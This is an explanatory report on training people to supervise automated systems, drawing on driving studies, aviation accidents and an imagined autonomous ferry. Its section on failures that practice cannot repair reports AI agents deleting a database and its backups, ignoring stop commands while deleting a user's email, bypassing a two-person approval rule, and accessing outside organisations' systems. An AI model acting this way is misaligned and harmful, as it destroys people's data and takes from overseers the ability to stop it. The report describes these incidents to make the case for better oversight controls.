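At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car travels about 27 metres in 0.8 seconds, so the faster response matters. However, drivers who received only instruction responded just as quickly as those who also practised, perhaps because the instruction stressed their responsibility, as DeGuzman's more successful video did. Practice does seem to have made steering steadier and reduced drivers' effort. But the evidence on steering is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. They present the practice group as better than both other groups, although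 only its advantage over the baseline group was statistically significant.

Before any takeover request came, the practice group also completed fewer on-screen tasks than either of the other groups and glanced at the screen less often. These drivers may have taken over more smoothly partly because they were less absorbed in the tasks. Watching the road more is good for safety, but it is a habit rather than a skill in taking over, and it might not last through months of uneventful driving in a car that allows people to look away.

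The voice told every driver what was wrong, so the experiment did not test whether drivers could notice a problem on their own. Wang and colleagues also tested drivers in a simulator straight after the training, so they could not say whether the gains would last or carry over to a real road.

Two earlier studies by a French group also favoured training. In *Fully Automated Driving* (2016), Payre, Cestac and Delhomme had 69 drivers practise with a simulated car and concluded that drivers should learn how the automation works so that they can recover manual control in an emergency. The group's *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* (2017) reported on 113 people given either simple training or elaborate training, which combined practice with an explanation of the system's logic. It reported that training shortened response times in emergencies and reduced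 how often drivers used the pedals. Drivers with the elaborate training also used the pedals less in the last failure than in the first. Less frequent pedal use probably means drivers had fewer mistakes to correct, although a count cannot show whether they braked hard enough. The experiment also cannot show which part of the elaborate training helped, the practice or the explanation.

The realism of the practice may also matter. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi, 2020) compared several short introductions to automated driving. The introductions improved drivers' first takeover, but only practice in high-fidelity virtual reality improved its quality. But after three takeover requests, drivers in every group did about as well as those who had practised in the most realistic version. As with AFIRA, training mainly improved the response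 to the first failure.

A much larger difference appeared in a simulator study by the University of Nottingham and the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. According to the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), the participants were experienced drivers, and the training in how to behave included a checklist. The University of Nottingham reports that trained drivers first looked at the road an average of 7.3 seconds after the request, compared with 21 seconds for drivers who had received only an operating manual. But even 7.3 seconds would be too slow for the shorter warnings that Wang and colleagues used. The Nottingham drivers must have had much more time, so the result is weak evidence about emergencies.

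There is some evidence that takeover training transfers to different equipment. In *Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers*, Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018) trained people with a virtual-reality headset, a user manual or a fixed simulator, then tested them in a more advanced simulator. The type of training affected how they took over. Drivers also preferred the headset, but their preference is not evidence that they learned more from it.

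None of these results shows that practising a takeover for roadworks helps with a different kind of failure. The Dutch experiment with varied engine and rudder failures is still the better evidence on that question.

### When a faster takeover is worse

A short takeover time can indicate a poor takeover. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time to take over do so quickly but poorly, and tend to overreact. With more time, they respond later but control the car better, until extra time stops helping. If the request comes very early, they may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

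Drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex, and this takes about as long in one situation as in another. Understanding the situation takes longer. Calvert (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, especially with reflexive actions, but awareness was not the main influence on the quality of the takeover. A driver can also respond sooner by not trying to understand the situation, for example by braking hard for roadworks without checking for a lorry behind.

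A poor choice of measure can hide a bad takeover. Researchers sometimes judge a takeover by how close the car came to a collision, measured in seconds, and treat a larger margin as better. But Liang and colleagues note that a driver can get a large margin by braking abruptly. Trainers who announce everyone's response time after each exercise will get faster responses, but they should also record which action each trainee chose and how it affected surrounding traffic.

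In the last of three studies, each with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants check an AI agent's work using a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the display, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Surprise makes hasty responses more likely. One remedy is a short routine in which people settle themselves and look around before they act. The airline pilots who learned such a routine did not fly detectably better. The routine also takes time, which matters little when a failure develops over several minutes but can be dangerous when it develops in seconds. On the ferry, it would usually make sense to order the vessel to hold position before starting the routine.

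In stress-exposure training, people practise under noise, time limits or competing tasks so that the pressure becomes familiar. The Chinese experiment gives only a hint of whether this works. Drivers in its practice group found takeovers less demanding than the other groups did, and their heart rates rose less than the baseline group's, but only by 0.7 beats a minute. Ordinary repetition may explain both effects, so they do not show that adding stress on purpose would help.

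### A time budget for the kayak

Suppose the kayak appears on the forward camera 60 seconds before the ferry would hit it, and the ferry needs 20 seconds to stop. The supervisor then has 40 seconds to order the ferry to stop. These times are invented, but they show where practice can help.

| Step | Before practice | After practice | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the kayak | 20 s | 20 s | Nothing, because she is looking at another ferry |
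| Understanding that the software has missed it | 12 s | 8 s | She goes straight to the list of detected objects |
| Deciding what to do | 8 s | 3 s | She has chosen between stopping and steering in similar cases |
| Giving the order | 5 s | 2 s | She knows where the control is |
| Total | 45 s | 33 s | |

Before practice, the ferry would not stop until 65 seconds, so it hits the kayak. After practice, it stops at 53 seconds, with seven seconds to spare. This leaves time for a second attempt if the order fails. If she sees after three seconds that the ferry is not slowing, and takes two more to try another method that works equally fast, the ferry stops at 58 seconds. A five-second calming routine before the first order would still let her stop the ferry in time if that order worked, but not if she needed a second attempt.

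Noticing the kayak takes the longest, and practising the order doesn't shorten that time. If she learned to look at each ferry's camera more often and noticed the kayak after 10 seconds, she would save almost as much time as the rest of her practice saves. She could save another eight seconds by not checking whether the software has missed the kayak, but she would then stop ferries for kayaks the software was already steering around.

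The operator can also lengthen the time budget. Liang and colleagues recommend a budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the car studies where they could calculate it, the buffer averaged 6 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. The practised ferry supervisor takes over in 33 seconds and has 27 left, but the ferry needs 20 of those to stop. Running the ferry more slowly at dusk would give her more time without further training.

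### Stepping in when nothing is wrong

Intervening when the system was doing well is an error too. It may cause a delay, or a new danger if a ship is close behind. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) examined how people decide when to step in. Their 27 participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Their task was to help the robot explore as much as possible, and they could intervene once in each tunnel by giving it a point to head for. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that moment and compared the area the robot explored with what it would have explored alone.

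The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 participants with intermediate experience and the 5 with substantial experience. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while the more experienced participants gave it time to free itself. On average, the robot explored no more when novices intervened than it did alone, and sometimes it explored less. The other two groups improved on the robot's own performance. In one tunnel, however, the robot did better alone than with human help. It got into real difficulty there only near the end of the mission, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, and few participants noticed.

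Novices also tended to point the robot in a poor direction, so stepping in later would not have solved all their problems. They would have found it hard to tell that they needed training. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7 out of 10, the most experienced group 6.8, and the intermediate group only 4.2.

The study compares people with different backgrounds, so it does not show that a course could turn novices into experts. Participants reported their own experience, and the most experienced group had only five people. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

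The experienced participants' patience would not suit every system either. A robot stuck in a tunnel can usually wait another ten seconds, but a kayaker in front of a ferry may not be able to. A simple rule from decision theory shows the difference. Stepping in is worthwhile when:

chance that something is wrong × harm prevented > chance that nothing is wrong × harm caused by stepping in

If leaving the robot stuck is as bad as interrupting it needlessly, the supervisor should interrupt only when a failure is more likely than not. If hitting the kayak would be 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, she should stop the ferry even when the chance of hitting it is only about one in 1,000. A ship close behind makes stopping more dangerous, so she should require more evidence before she stops.

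Trainees therefore need to practise with different stakes, and with some cases where it is best to let the system continue. A course that only lists the system's faults may make people too quick to intervene. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Krampell and colleagues as evidence that learning about an automated car's limits can make drivers less willing to rely on it. In the tunnel study, most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. That would reduce needless interventions, but the robot cannot ask for help when it fails to detect that it is repeating itself.

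### Failures that practice cannot repair

Practice assumes that the supervisor has a working control and enough time to use it, which is sometimes untrue with AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern a person's ability to limit, stop or reverse what the agent does.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of these, with a highly autonomous agent |
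|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the problem is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or pass control to a person does not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair: people cannot undo or put right what happened | 42 | 20 |

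One incident can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together could count it more than once. The counts come from publicly reported cases and do not show how common these failures are. Many of the 42 failed interventions and handoffs involved chatbots that carried on after a user objected, which is a different problem from an agent that keeps deleting files.

The "no timely intervention" category includes missing checkpoints, where an agent completes a serious action without pausing for human approval, but these are not counted separately. In one such case, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records with a request that looked routine. The system logged the export only after the data had left. In another incident in the category, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds, probably too fast for even a supervisor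 who had practised stopping it every day.

In other cases, people tried to stop the agent in time but could not. A director at Meta saw an agent begin deleting her email and repeatedly used her phone to order it to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. At an Australian telecommunications company, an agent kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

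Practising with that agent might have helped the director a little, by teaching her that commands from her phone did not work and that she needed to go straight to the computer. But the real remedy is a stop control that works from wherever the supervisor is. An agent may also fail to follow a typed instruction not to change anything, so the company that runs it has to withhold permission for destructive actions and keep backups that the agent cannot delete.

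An approval step helps only if it is enforced. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. People can still get wrong results when the controls work. The browser agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied let people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions, but people working with it got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets.

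Before training anyone to stop an agent, an organisation should test the stop command on the real agent, from every device a supervisor might use, while the agent carries out a harmless task. The course should include at least one exercise in which the usual command fails and the trainee has to find another way to stop the agent. If the command always works in training but not on the real agent, trainees will learn to give it without checking that the agent has stopped.

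## Checking the simulator against real failures

If a stop command works more reliably in the simulator than at sea, trainees learn to rely on it too much. A course can also mislead them by leaving out the failure they will meet, giving the wrong cues for it, or rewarding a response that is dangerous in the real system. To find such faults, a trainer has to compare the exercises with what happened when real systems failed.

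### What realism contributes

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real system. Physical fidelity covers how the simulator looks, sounds and moves, and how its controls feel. Functional fidelity covers whether it presents the right information at the right moment and responds to the trainee as the real system would.

Suppose the ferry school builds an exact copy of the control room, but every simulated fault sets off an alarm. The copy has high physical fidelity but poor functional fidelity for silent faults. A laptop that shows a frozen camera picture beside a position that is still changing looks nothing like the control room, but it lets the trainee practice the comparison she will have to make on the job.

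How much each kind of fidelity matters depends on the skill. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions*, interviewed ten experienced instructors and course designers. One thought that a simulator for thinking skills needs to present the problem faithfully more than it needs to look right. Two others said that pilots should learn aircraft-specific skills in something that behaves like the aircraft, and two advised against training airline pilots in small aircraft, which handle differently. By the same reasoning, a trainee can use a laptop to learn to spot a frozen camera, but needs a helm and a simulated hull that respond like the real ones to practise steering a ferry by hand.

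These are experts' opinions, and driving studies support only part of them. Ebnali and colleagues found that realistic practice gave drivers an advantage, but it did not last beyond the first few takeovers.

Pilots seem to tolerate some physical mismatch. *Flight Simulation Scenarios for Commercial Pilot Training and Crew State Monitoring* (Comstock, Prinzel and colleagues, 2020) reports on 13 airline crews who flew a long scenario in a NASA simulator that combined the displays of a Boeing 787 with the flight behaviour of a 757. Of the ratings, 82% were "excellent" or "very good", and 68% of the pilots thought the scenario was better than those at their airlines. One pilot rated it lower because the displays and controls were unfamiliar. The ratings do not measure whether the pilots learned anything or whether the training would transfer to real flights.

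More realism can do harm. After a crash in 2001, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that simulators without motion, or simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about extreme flight conditions because they were less likely to introduce incorrect information. If a simulator moves, sounds and looks like their aircraft, pilots will presumably also trust the things it gets wrong, whereas they have little reason to think that a diagram handles like an aircraft.

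### When training makes people worse

Training can make people worse at the job, which is called negative transfer. This is most likely when the exercise looks like the real situation but differs in something essential, because people then use the method that worked in the exercise.

Researchers have seldom shown convincingly that simulator training prepares people for real failures. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies, most of them in laboratories, so they interviewed ten experts. Eight worked in aviation, one at sea and one in medicine. The researchers recruited all ten from their own network and took notes instead of recording the interviews. The experts agreed that organisations rarely measure the effects of their training, partly because much of it is compulsory. Their examples are therefore recollections, but they show several ways a course can go wrong.

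Drilling one response can make people use it in the wrong situation. Pilots repeatedly practise aborting a take-off within a second of an engine failure. One expert said that 90% of pilots also aborted when a tyre burst. He considered this wrong because the damage halves the braking and the aircraft then runs off the end of the runway.

Simplified practice can hide the hard part of a job. The medical expert described a drug that takes about 15 ampoules and several people to prepare. Staff had practised with a salt solution that one person could prepare in time, but in a real emergency one person could not prepare the drug alone. The hospital now teaches the procedure only when it has expired stocks of the real drug to practise with.

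A technique can also work in a simulator but be dangerous in reality. One pilot had learned to rescue a late landing in a heavy Boeing 737-900 by touching down with the engines still powered. An instructor who looked only at the landing would have approved. The pilot later found out that if the real aircraft bounces with too much power on, the panels that hold it down retract and it starts flying again.

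Time pressure can have a similar effect. An instructor agreed with a trainee's choice of a distant but safe airport, then asked him to land at a small site in the mountains because the session was running out of time. The trainee thought it would have been better to end the exercise there.

The experts disagreed about exercises in which trainees deliberately ignore a warning to practise the emergency that follows. Two thought pilots could keep the exercise separate from real life if someone explained the difference, but three worried that pilots would learn to ignore stall warnings. The experiment by Landman and colleagues on self-induced stalls did not settle this. Medical instructors avoid the problem by making the mistake themselves, often without the students knowing, and then handing over the patient. On the ferries, an instructor could play a colleague who is finishing a shift and hands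 over a vessel with a camera that has already frozen.

Negative transfer is hard to notice because the trainee may do very well on the course. Pennings and colleagues advise instructors to correct a bad method even when it produces a good result. The experts also wanted instructors to tell trainees how the simulator differs from the real system.

### A recovery technique that worked in the simulator

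Five well-known failures show what such gaps can lead to. For each, the useful questions are what people had practised, what cues they had, what they did, and what investigators said about their training. Accident reports contain little about the many days when the same training served people well, so they are better for finding faults in a course than for measuring its overall value.

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747. It crashed shortly afterwards, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. According to the NTSB report, the aircraft had twice flown through wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft.

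The first officer, who was flying, had taken the airline's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. Its classroom course taught that the rudder is the most effective way to control roll when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, but the instructor also warned pilots to use it smoothly and in small amounts.

In the simulator, pilots heard that they were taking off behind a 747. After light turbulence, the aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then more than 90 degrees the other. To make sure it rolled that far, the airline had programmed the simulator to suppress the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. Pilots did not know this, and instructors urged them to react quickly. The first officer received the program's simulator training four times between November 1997 and December 2000.

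The investigators later had six pilots fly the exercise with different combinations of control wheel and rudder, from partial wheel alone to full use of both. The maximum bank angle averaged between 104 and 107 degrees with every combination. Because every response led to about the same result, the exercise could not teach pilots which one was right. It also gave them the impression that large control movements have little effect at first, which is not true of the real aircraft.

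The simulator's pedals also moved too far. At 240 knots, the real aircraft should limit pedal travel to 7.9 degrees, but when the six pilots pushed the simulator's pedals fully, they moved between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. Some of the pilots did not feel the pedals reach a stop.

The cues on Flight 587 were mild. The aircraft was already banking 23 degrees to the left when it met the second wake, which would have rolled it about 10 degrees further. The first officer turned the wheel sharply to the right and pushed the right pedal. Over the next six and a half seconds he alternated full left and right rudder, until the tail fin broke off under about twice the greatest load engineers expect in service. If he had stopped at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

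A check against incident records would have shown that the exercise, which rolled pilots past 90 degrees, was unrealistic. In reports of wake encounters by large airliners from 1988 to 1999, pilots usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and none reported more than 60. Many of those reports already existed when the airline was running the exercise.

In May 1997, one of the airline's managers wrote that its simulators did not accurately reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in these conditions and were "very likely" to give pilots false confidence. That August, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the US aviation regulator called the program "excellent" but criticised its emphasis on the rudder. The airline replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first, and it added a segment on proper rudder use to its training video.

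The simulator may not have created the first officer's habit. A captain recalled a 1997 flight on which the first officer responded to wake turbulence with rapid, full rudder inputs and insisted that the program had taught him to do so. His first simulator session in the program was in November of that year, so he may have had the habit before then, perhaps from the classroom.

The aircraft's design also contributed. Its pedals took less force to move than those of any other airliner the investigators compared, and they were twice as sensitive at 250 knots as at 165. Pilots had not learned that the pedals' travel shrinks as speed rises. The official finding attributes the loads to the first officer's rudder inputs and lists the rudder design and the training program as contributing factors. According to a later NTSB letter, the staff's draft listed training first, and the board reversed the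 order. Two members voted against the change, presumably because they disagreed with the majority about how much weight each factor deserved.

### Failures missing from the course

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot when ice disrupted its airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011) reports that a co-pilot then raised the nose, and the Airbus A330 climbed from 35,000 to 38,000 feet before falling at 10,000 feet per minute.

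The pilots had strong cues and did not use them. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots never mentioned it. They did not mention the aircraft's shaking either. But they had no direct display of the angle at which the wing met the air, which would have shown the stall most clearly. Kahn and colleagues also describe a flurry of other alerts that made it very hard to recognise what was happening.

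France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2012), found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the appropriate procedure and never diagnosed the stall. Its explanations included a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. FlightGlobal quotes the agency as saying that startle and emotional shock caused the pilot's excessive inputs, and that his lack of practice in the delicate handling needed at that height made matters worse.

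Adding a high-altitude stall to the course would fill the obvious gap, if the stall came unannounced and among other alarms. Engineers also had a role in reducing the risk. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France already knew the airspeed probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had confirmed that probe icing was a severe failure but had not made the modification mandatory.

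In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots faced a software function they had not learned to expect. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to help prevent stalls, but faulty sensor readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly when the plane was not at risk of stalling. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

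Kahn and colleagues report that Boeing had not adequately told pilots about the change. They also cite the US investigators' finding that pilots responded differently on the two accident flights and on a third that narrowly avoided a crash. None of these responses matched what Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard.

Boeing had in effect counted on pilots to catch the fault. A manufacturer can test that assumption by putting ordinary pilots in a simulator, giving them all the cues the failure would produce without warning them beforehand, and seeing how many respond as expected. If many do not, the hazard is more serious than the manufacturer thought, and the design has to change before anyone writes a training course.

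Training can easily miss small changes to familiar machines. In *Pilot training review*, a study for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, Fletcher (2017) notes that experienced pilots take a shortened course when they move to another aircraft type, and that they probably need less training if both types come from the same manufacturer. A shorter course is sensible when the aircraft are alike, but it will leave out any difference that instructors haven't been told about.

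### Supervisors who approved or looked away

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Army's guidance was for crews to use the automatic engagement mode by default, because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Kahn and colleagues also cite a criticism that air-defence training emphasised rote drills over judgment.

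In some of the incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode, in which it identifies and ranks targets but a person must approve the engagement. The person approved a target the system had misidentified, which is a commission error. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, blamed a chain of human and machine failures. It found the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it.

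Fast drills prepare a crew for a real missile, but these incidents required someone to doubt a label on a screen. Teaching crews to doubt labels might still not have been enough. The US Navy trained crews of its similar AEGIS system to expect faulty identification equipment and had several sailors identify each target. In 1988, the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

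On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing the road at night in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* says the operator had been in charge of the vehicle for about 19 minutes. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device.

The vehicle gave the operator almost no warning. According to Smart Cities Dive, its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, adds that the alert to the operator came a second later. At 40 miles per hour, the car was then less than four metres from the woman. Drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.72 seconds on average, so however much the operator had practised answering alerts, she could have reacted in time only if she was already watching the road.

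The operator probably didn't need a simulator to learn not to watch video while supervising the car. According to the investigators' findings reported in Fortune, Uber had no formal safety plan and had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one less than five months before the crash. A second operator might have noticed the video, although automation bias affects teams as well. The developers had also disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. Uber told the investigators that its newer software would have recognised the woman who was hit and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

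### Sorting the gaps

The five cases call for different remedies, and more training is only sometimes the right one.

| Gap | Clearest case | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| The course leaves the failure out | Air France 447: no practice in high-altitude handling. 737 MAX: a function that pilots did not know about | Add the failure, or first make sure that instructors know the function exists |
| The course includes it in the wrong form | Patriot: drills in speed, when crews had to question an identification | Change the decision that trainees practise |
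| The simulator reproduces it wrongly | American 587: controls that did not respond and a roll far beyond any reported | Correct the exercise or withdraw it |
| Working conditions defeat what people know | Tempe: one operator, a quiet drive and weak oversight | Change the staffing and check what supervisors do on ordinary shifts |

To judge whether design was the main cause, it helps to ask whether a well-trained person with the same cues and time could have avoided the crash. Such a pilot could probably have recovered Flight 447, since the French investigators thought a correct diagnosis would have made recovery possible. Flight 587 would have been safe if the pilot had done less. Training matters a great deal in both cases, though better probes on Flight 447 and heavier pedals on Flight 587 would also have helped.

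Design was the main cause of the 737 MAX accidents. One of the three crews avoided a crash, but a safe design cannot depend on a response that the other two did not give. In Tempe, an attentive operator might have prevented the death, but the car could not classify a person crossing the road and had no working emergency braking. It is harder to say whether training or design was the main cause of the Patriot incidents, because the crews' training and the system's displays and software encouraged the same response.

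Fletcher found many studies that identify a problem in pilots' performance and recommend training for it without saying what the training should contain. An organisation that responds to an incident with the same kind of recommendation may leave a faulty display in place and hold the next supervisor responsible for noticing information the display does not show.

### When an update changes the system

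A software update can make a course inaccurate after supervisors have taken it. This is especially likely with systems that learn from data, because even their developers may not be able to list everything an update changed.

Car owners already receive such updates without training. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them software with more prominent alerts and additional checks to keep drivers engaged. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with an optional text summary but no training or certification. The following April, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

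Chatbots change quickly too. The physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, and those in the group's next trial used ChatGPT-5.1. A physician who had learned where the older model tended to fail might have focused on the wrong cases with the newer one, though neither trial tested this.

An update can improve a system's average performance and still catch supervisors out. Suppose the ferry software misjudges 40 of 1,000 recorded crossings. The supplier updates it, and the school runs the same recordings through the new version:

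errors after the update = old errors − errors fixed + new errors = 40 − 25 + 10 = 25

The software is better, but no supervisor has seen 10 of the 25 errors it now makes. Supervisors may also keep stopping ferries in the 25 situations that the software now handles correctly. They need to see examples of both kinds of change before their first shift with the new version. The school can prepare these examples only if the supplier announces updates and lets it run the recordings first.

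### Comparing scenarios with incident records

Aviation is a partial model for keeping a course consistent with real experience. Fletcher describes evidence-based training, which encourages each airline to base its pilots' regular refresher courses on problems in its own operations.

Comstock and colleagues worked from a wider set of accidents. An industry group had attributed 18 airliner accidents between 2001 and 2010 to loss of control in flight and found distraction in all of them, so the NASA team wrote events that would absorb a crew's attention. In one, the crew had to work through a long checklist after a hydraulic failure while another aircraft, visible on their navigation display throughout, headed for the same point at a conflicting altitude.

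The scenario also included wake turbulence after take-off. Airline pilots who had encountered similar wakes at low altitude adjusted the simulated one for the team, a step the airline in the Flight 587 case did not take. In another event, an aircraft meant to cross the runway sometimes blocked it. When this happened, the researchers told the pilots flying the scenario that it was not intended. In their next study, they replaced the aircraft with a fire truck parked beside the runway.

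A ferry school could compare its own scenarios with real events as follows.

1. Collect incidents and near misses from its own ferries and from similar systems elsewhere. Include successful rescues and needless stops.
2. Describe each event in the same terms: what failed, what the supervisor could see and when, how long she had, what she did, how many ferries she was watching, what she had practised, and which software version was running.
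3. Run every scenario and describe it in those terms too. The script may not mention that a control is disabled or that a fault always triggers an alarm.
4. Match events to scenarios by their cues, timing and correct response. Two failures with the same cause can look quite different on the screen.
5. Try several responses to each scenario, including wrong ones. If they all work equally well, or all fail, the exercise cannot teach the right one.
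6. Look for real events that support each scenario. A scenario without any may still be worth keeping, but someone should check that it is no more violent than the evidence allows.
7. Give each gap to whoever can close it, whether that is the instructor, the simulator's engineers, the ferry's designers or the manager who sets the shifts. Repeat the comparison after every serious incident and every update.

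The table applies this to six invented events and the six scenarios that the school wrote earlier.

| Event | Closest scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The camera freezes while the supervisor is helping another ferry, and she holds position in time | 6: the same | Covered |
| The reported position drifts 40 metres in ten minutes | 5: the position freezes | Left out, because the source keeps updating but is wrong |
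| The camera picture slows down for several minutes before it freezes | 1: the picture freezes at once | Wrong form |
| The software labels a kayak a wake, and the ferry takes 35 seconds to stop | 2: the ferry stops in 20 seconds | Wrong in the simulator |
| The radar freezes in fog, and a supervisor watching five ferries in her seventh hour misses it | 3: the same fault, with three ferries | Defeated by working conditions |
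| After an update, a ferry stops for mooring buoys that it used to pass | None | Changed by the update |

The school has a scenario on the same subject as five of the six events, but when cues, timing and response are compared too, it has prepared supervisors properly for only two. In one of those two, the supervisor missed the fault anyway. In the kayak scenario, an error in the simulator's stopping time could lead to a collision. The practised supervisor needed 33 of the 40 seconds she had, but the simulator assumes the ferry stops in 20 seconds. If the real ferry takes 35, she has only 25 seconds, and the ferry hits the kayak.

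Incident reports are useful for this work only if they describe the people supervising the machine as well as the machine itself. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had accessed outside organisations' computer systems. To use such an incident in a course, a trainer would need to know what the people monitoring the agents had practised, what they could see and how long they had to act.

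Records also have biases. The Flight 587 investigators noted that pilots often overestimate how far their aircraft rolled, so the school should rely on recorded data where it can. A more serious problem is that people report only the near misses they notice. If a camera froze for two minutes on an empty stretch of water and nobody noticed, there will be no report. The school can find some of these cases by searching the ferries' recordings for moments when two sources disagreed and the supervisor did nothing.

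## Preparing for failures that are rare on the job

A ferry supervisor who misses a frozen camera may have watched hundreds of crossings on which the camera worked. Her course had to show her failures often, because trainees learn little from an afternoon in which nothing goes wrong. A trainee might see six failures in a day on the course and then none for eight months at work. How rarely failures occur affects how often she looks for them and how much evidence she wants before she acts, so she may miss the next one even if the course taught her to recognise it.

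### Watching automation that works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how the reliability of automation affects the people monitoring it. Forty participants spent four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

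After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant automation was consistently unreliable, so the constancy seems to have mattered as well as the level of reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently see the malfunctions, but stopped looking for them when two other tasks needed attention.

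For the ferries, this suggests that the employer, rather than a training course, has to keep other work away from the supervisor. The experiment was also easier than a real shift, because the automation failed repeatedly within half an hour.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces these results with a computer model of how people learn. The model also reproduces another established finding, that people monitor automation better if they do the task themselves from time to time. A supervisor could steer each ferry herself for a few minutes on a quiet stretch of water, though nobody has shown that this would help her notice a kayak.

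Most supervisors will see far fewer failures than the participants did. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, describes a "black swan" as an event so rare that users do not expect it to happen to them. His example is a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users but that the typical user never encounters. A ferry company might know such a failure well from its records even though its supervisors have only ever seen the system work.

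Wickens recommends letting trainees experience a failure during the course. In a Berlin study, students who had experienced one were still checking thoroughly after 20 correct diagnoses. That is a much shorter run than a ferry supervisor may face, who may see 2,000 uneventful crossings before anything goes wrong.

### Rare targets in visual search

Visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among other objects, can measure the effect of rarity more exactly. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered displays for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* repeats these figures and lists similar results for mammograms, driving hazards and moving displays.

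Some failures occur far less than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Their success therefore depended on how often each kind of item appeared, and not just on how often they found anything. If people supervise ferries in the same way, frequent radar faults will not keep them ready for a kayak that the software has mislabelled as a wake.

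People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment that interrupted people to ask whether they had been thinking about the search. The best-supported explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target.

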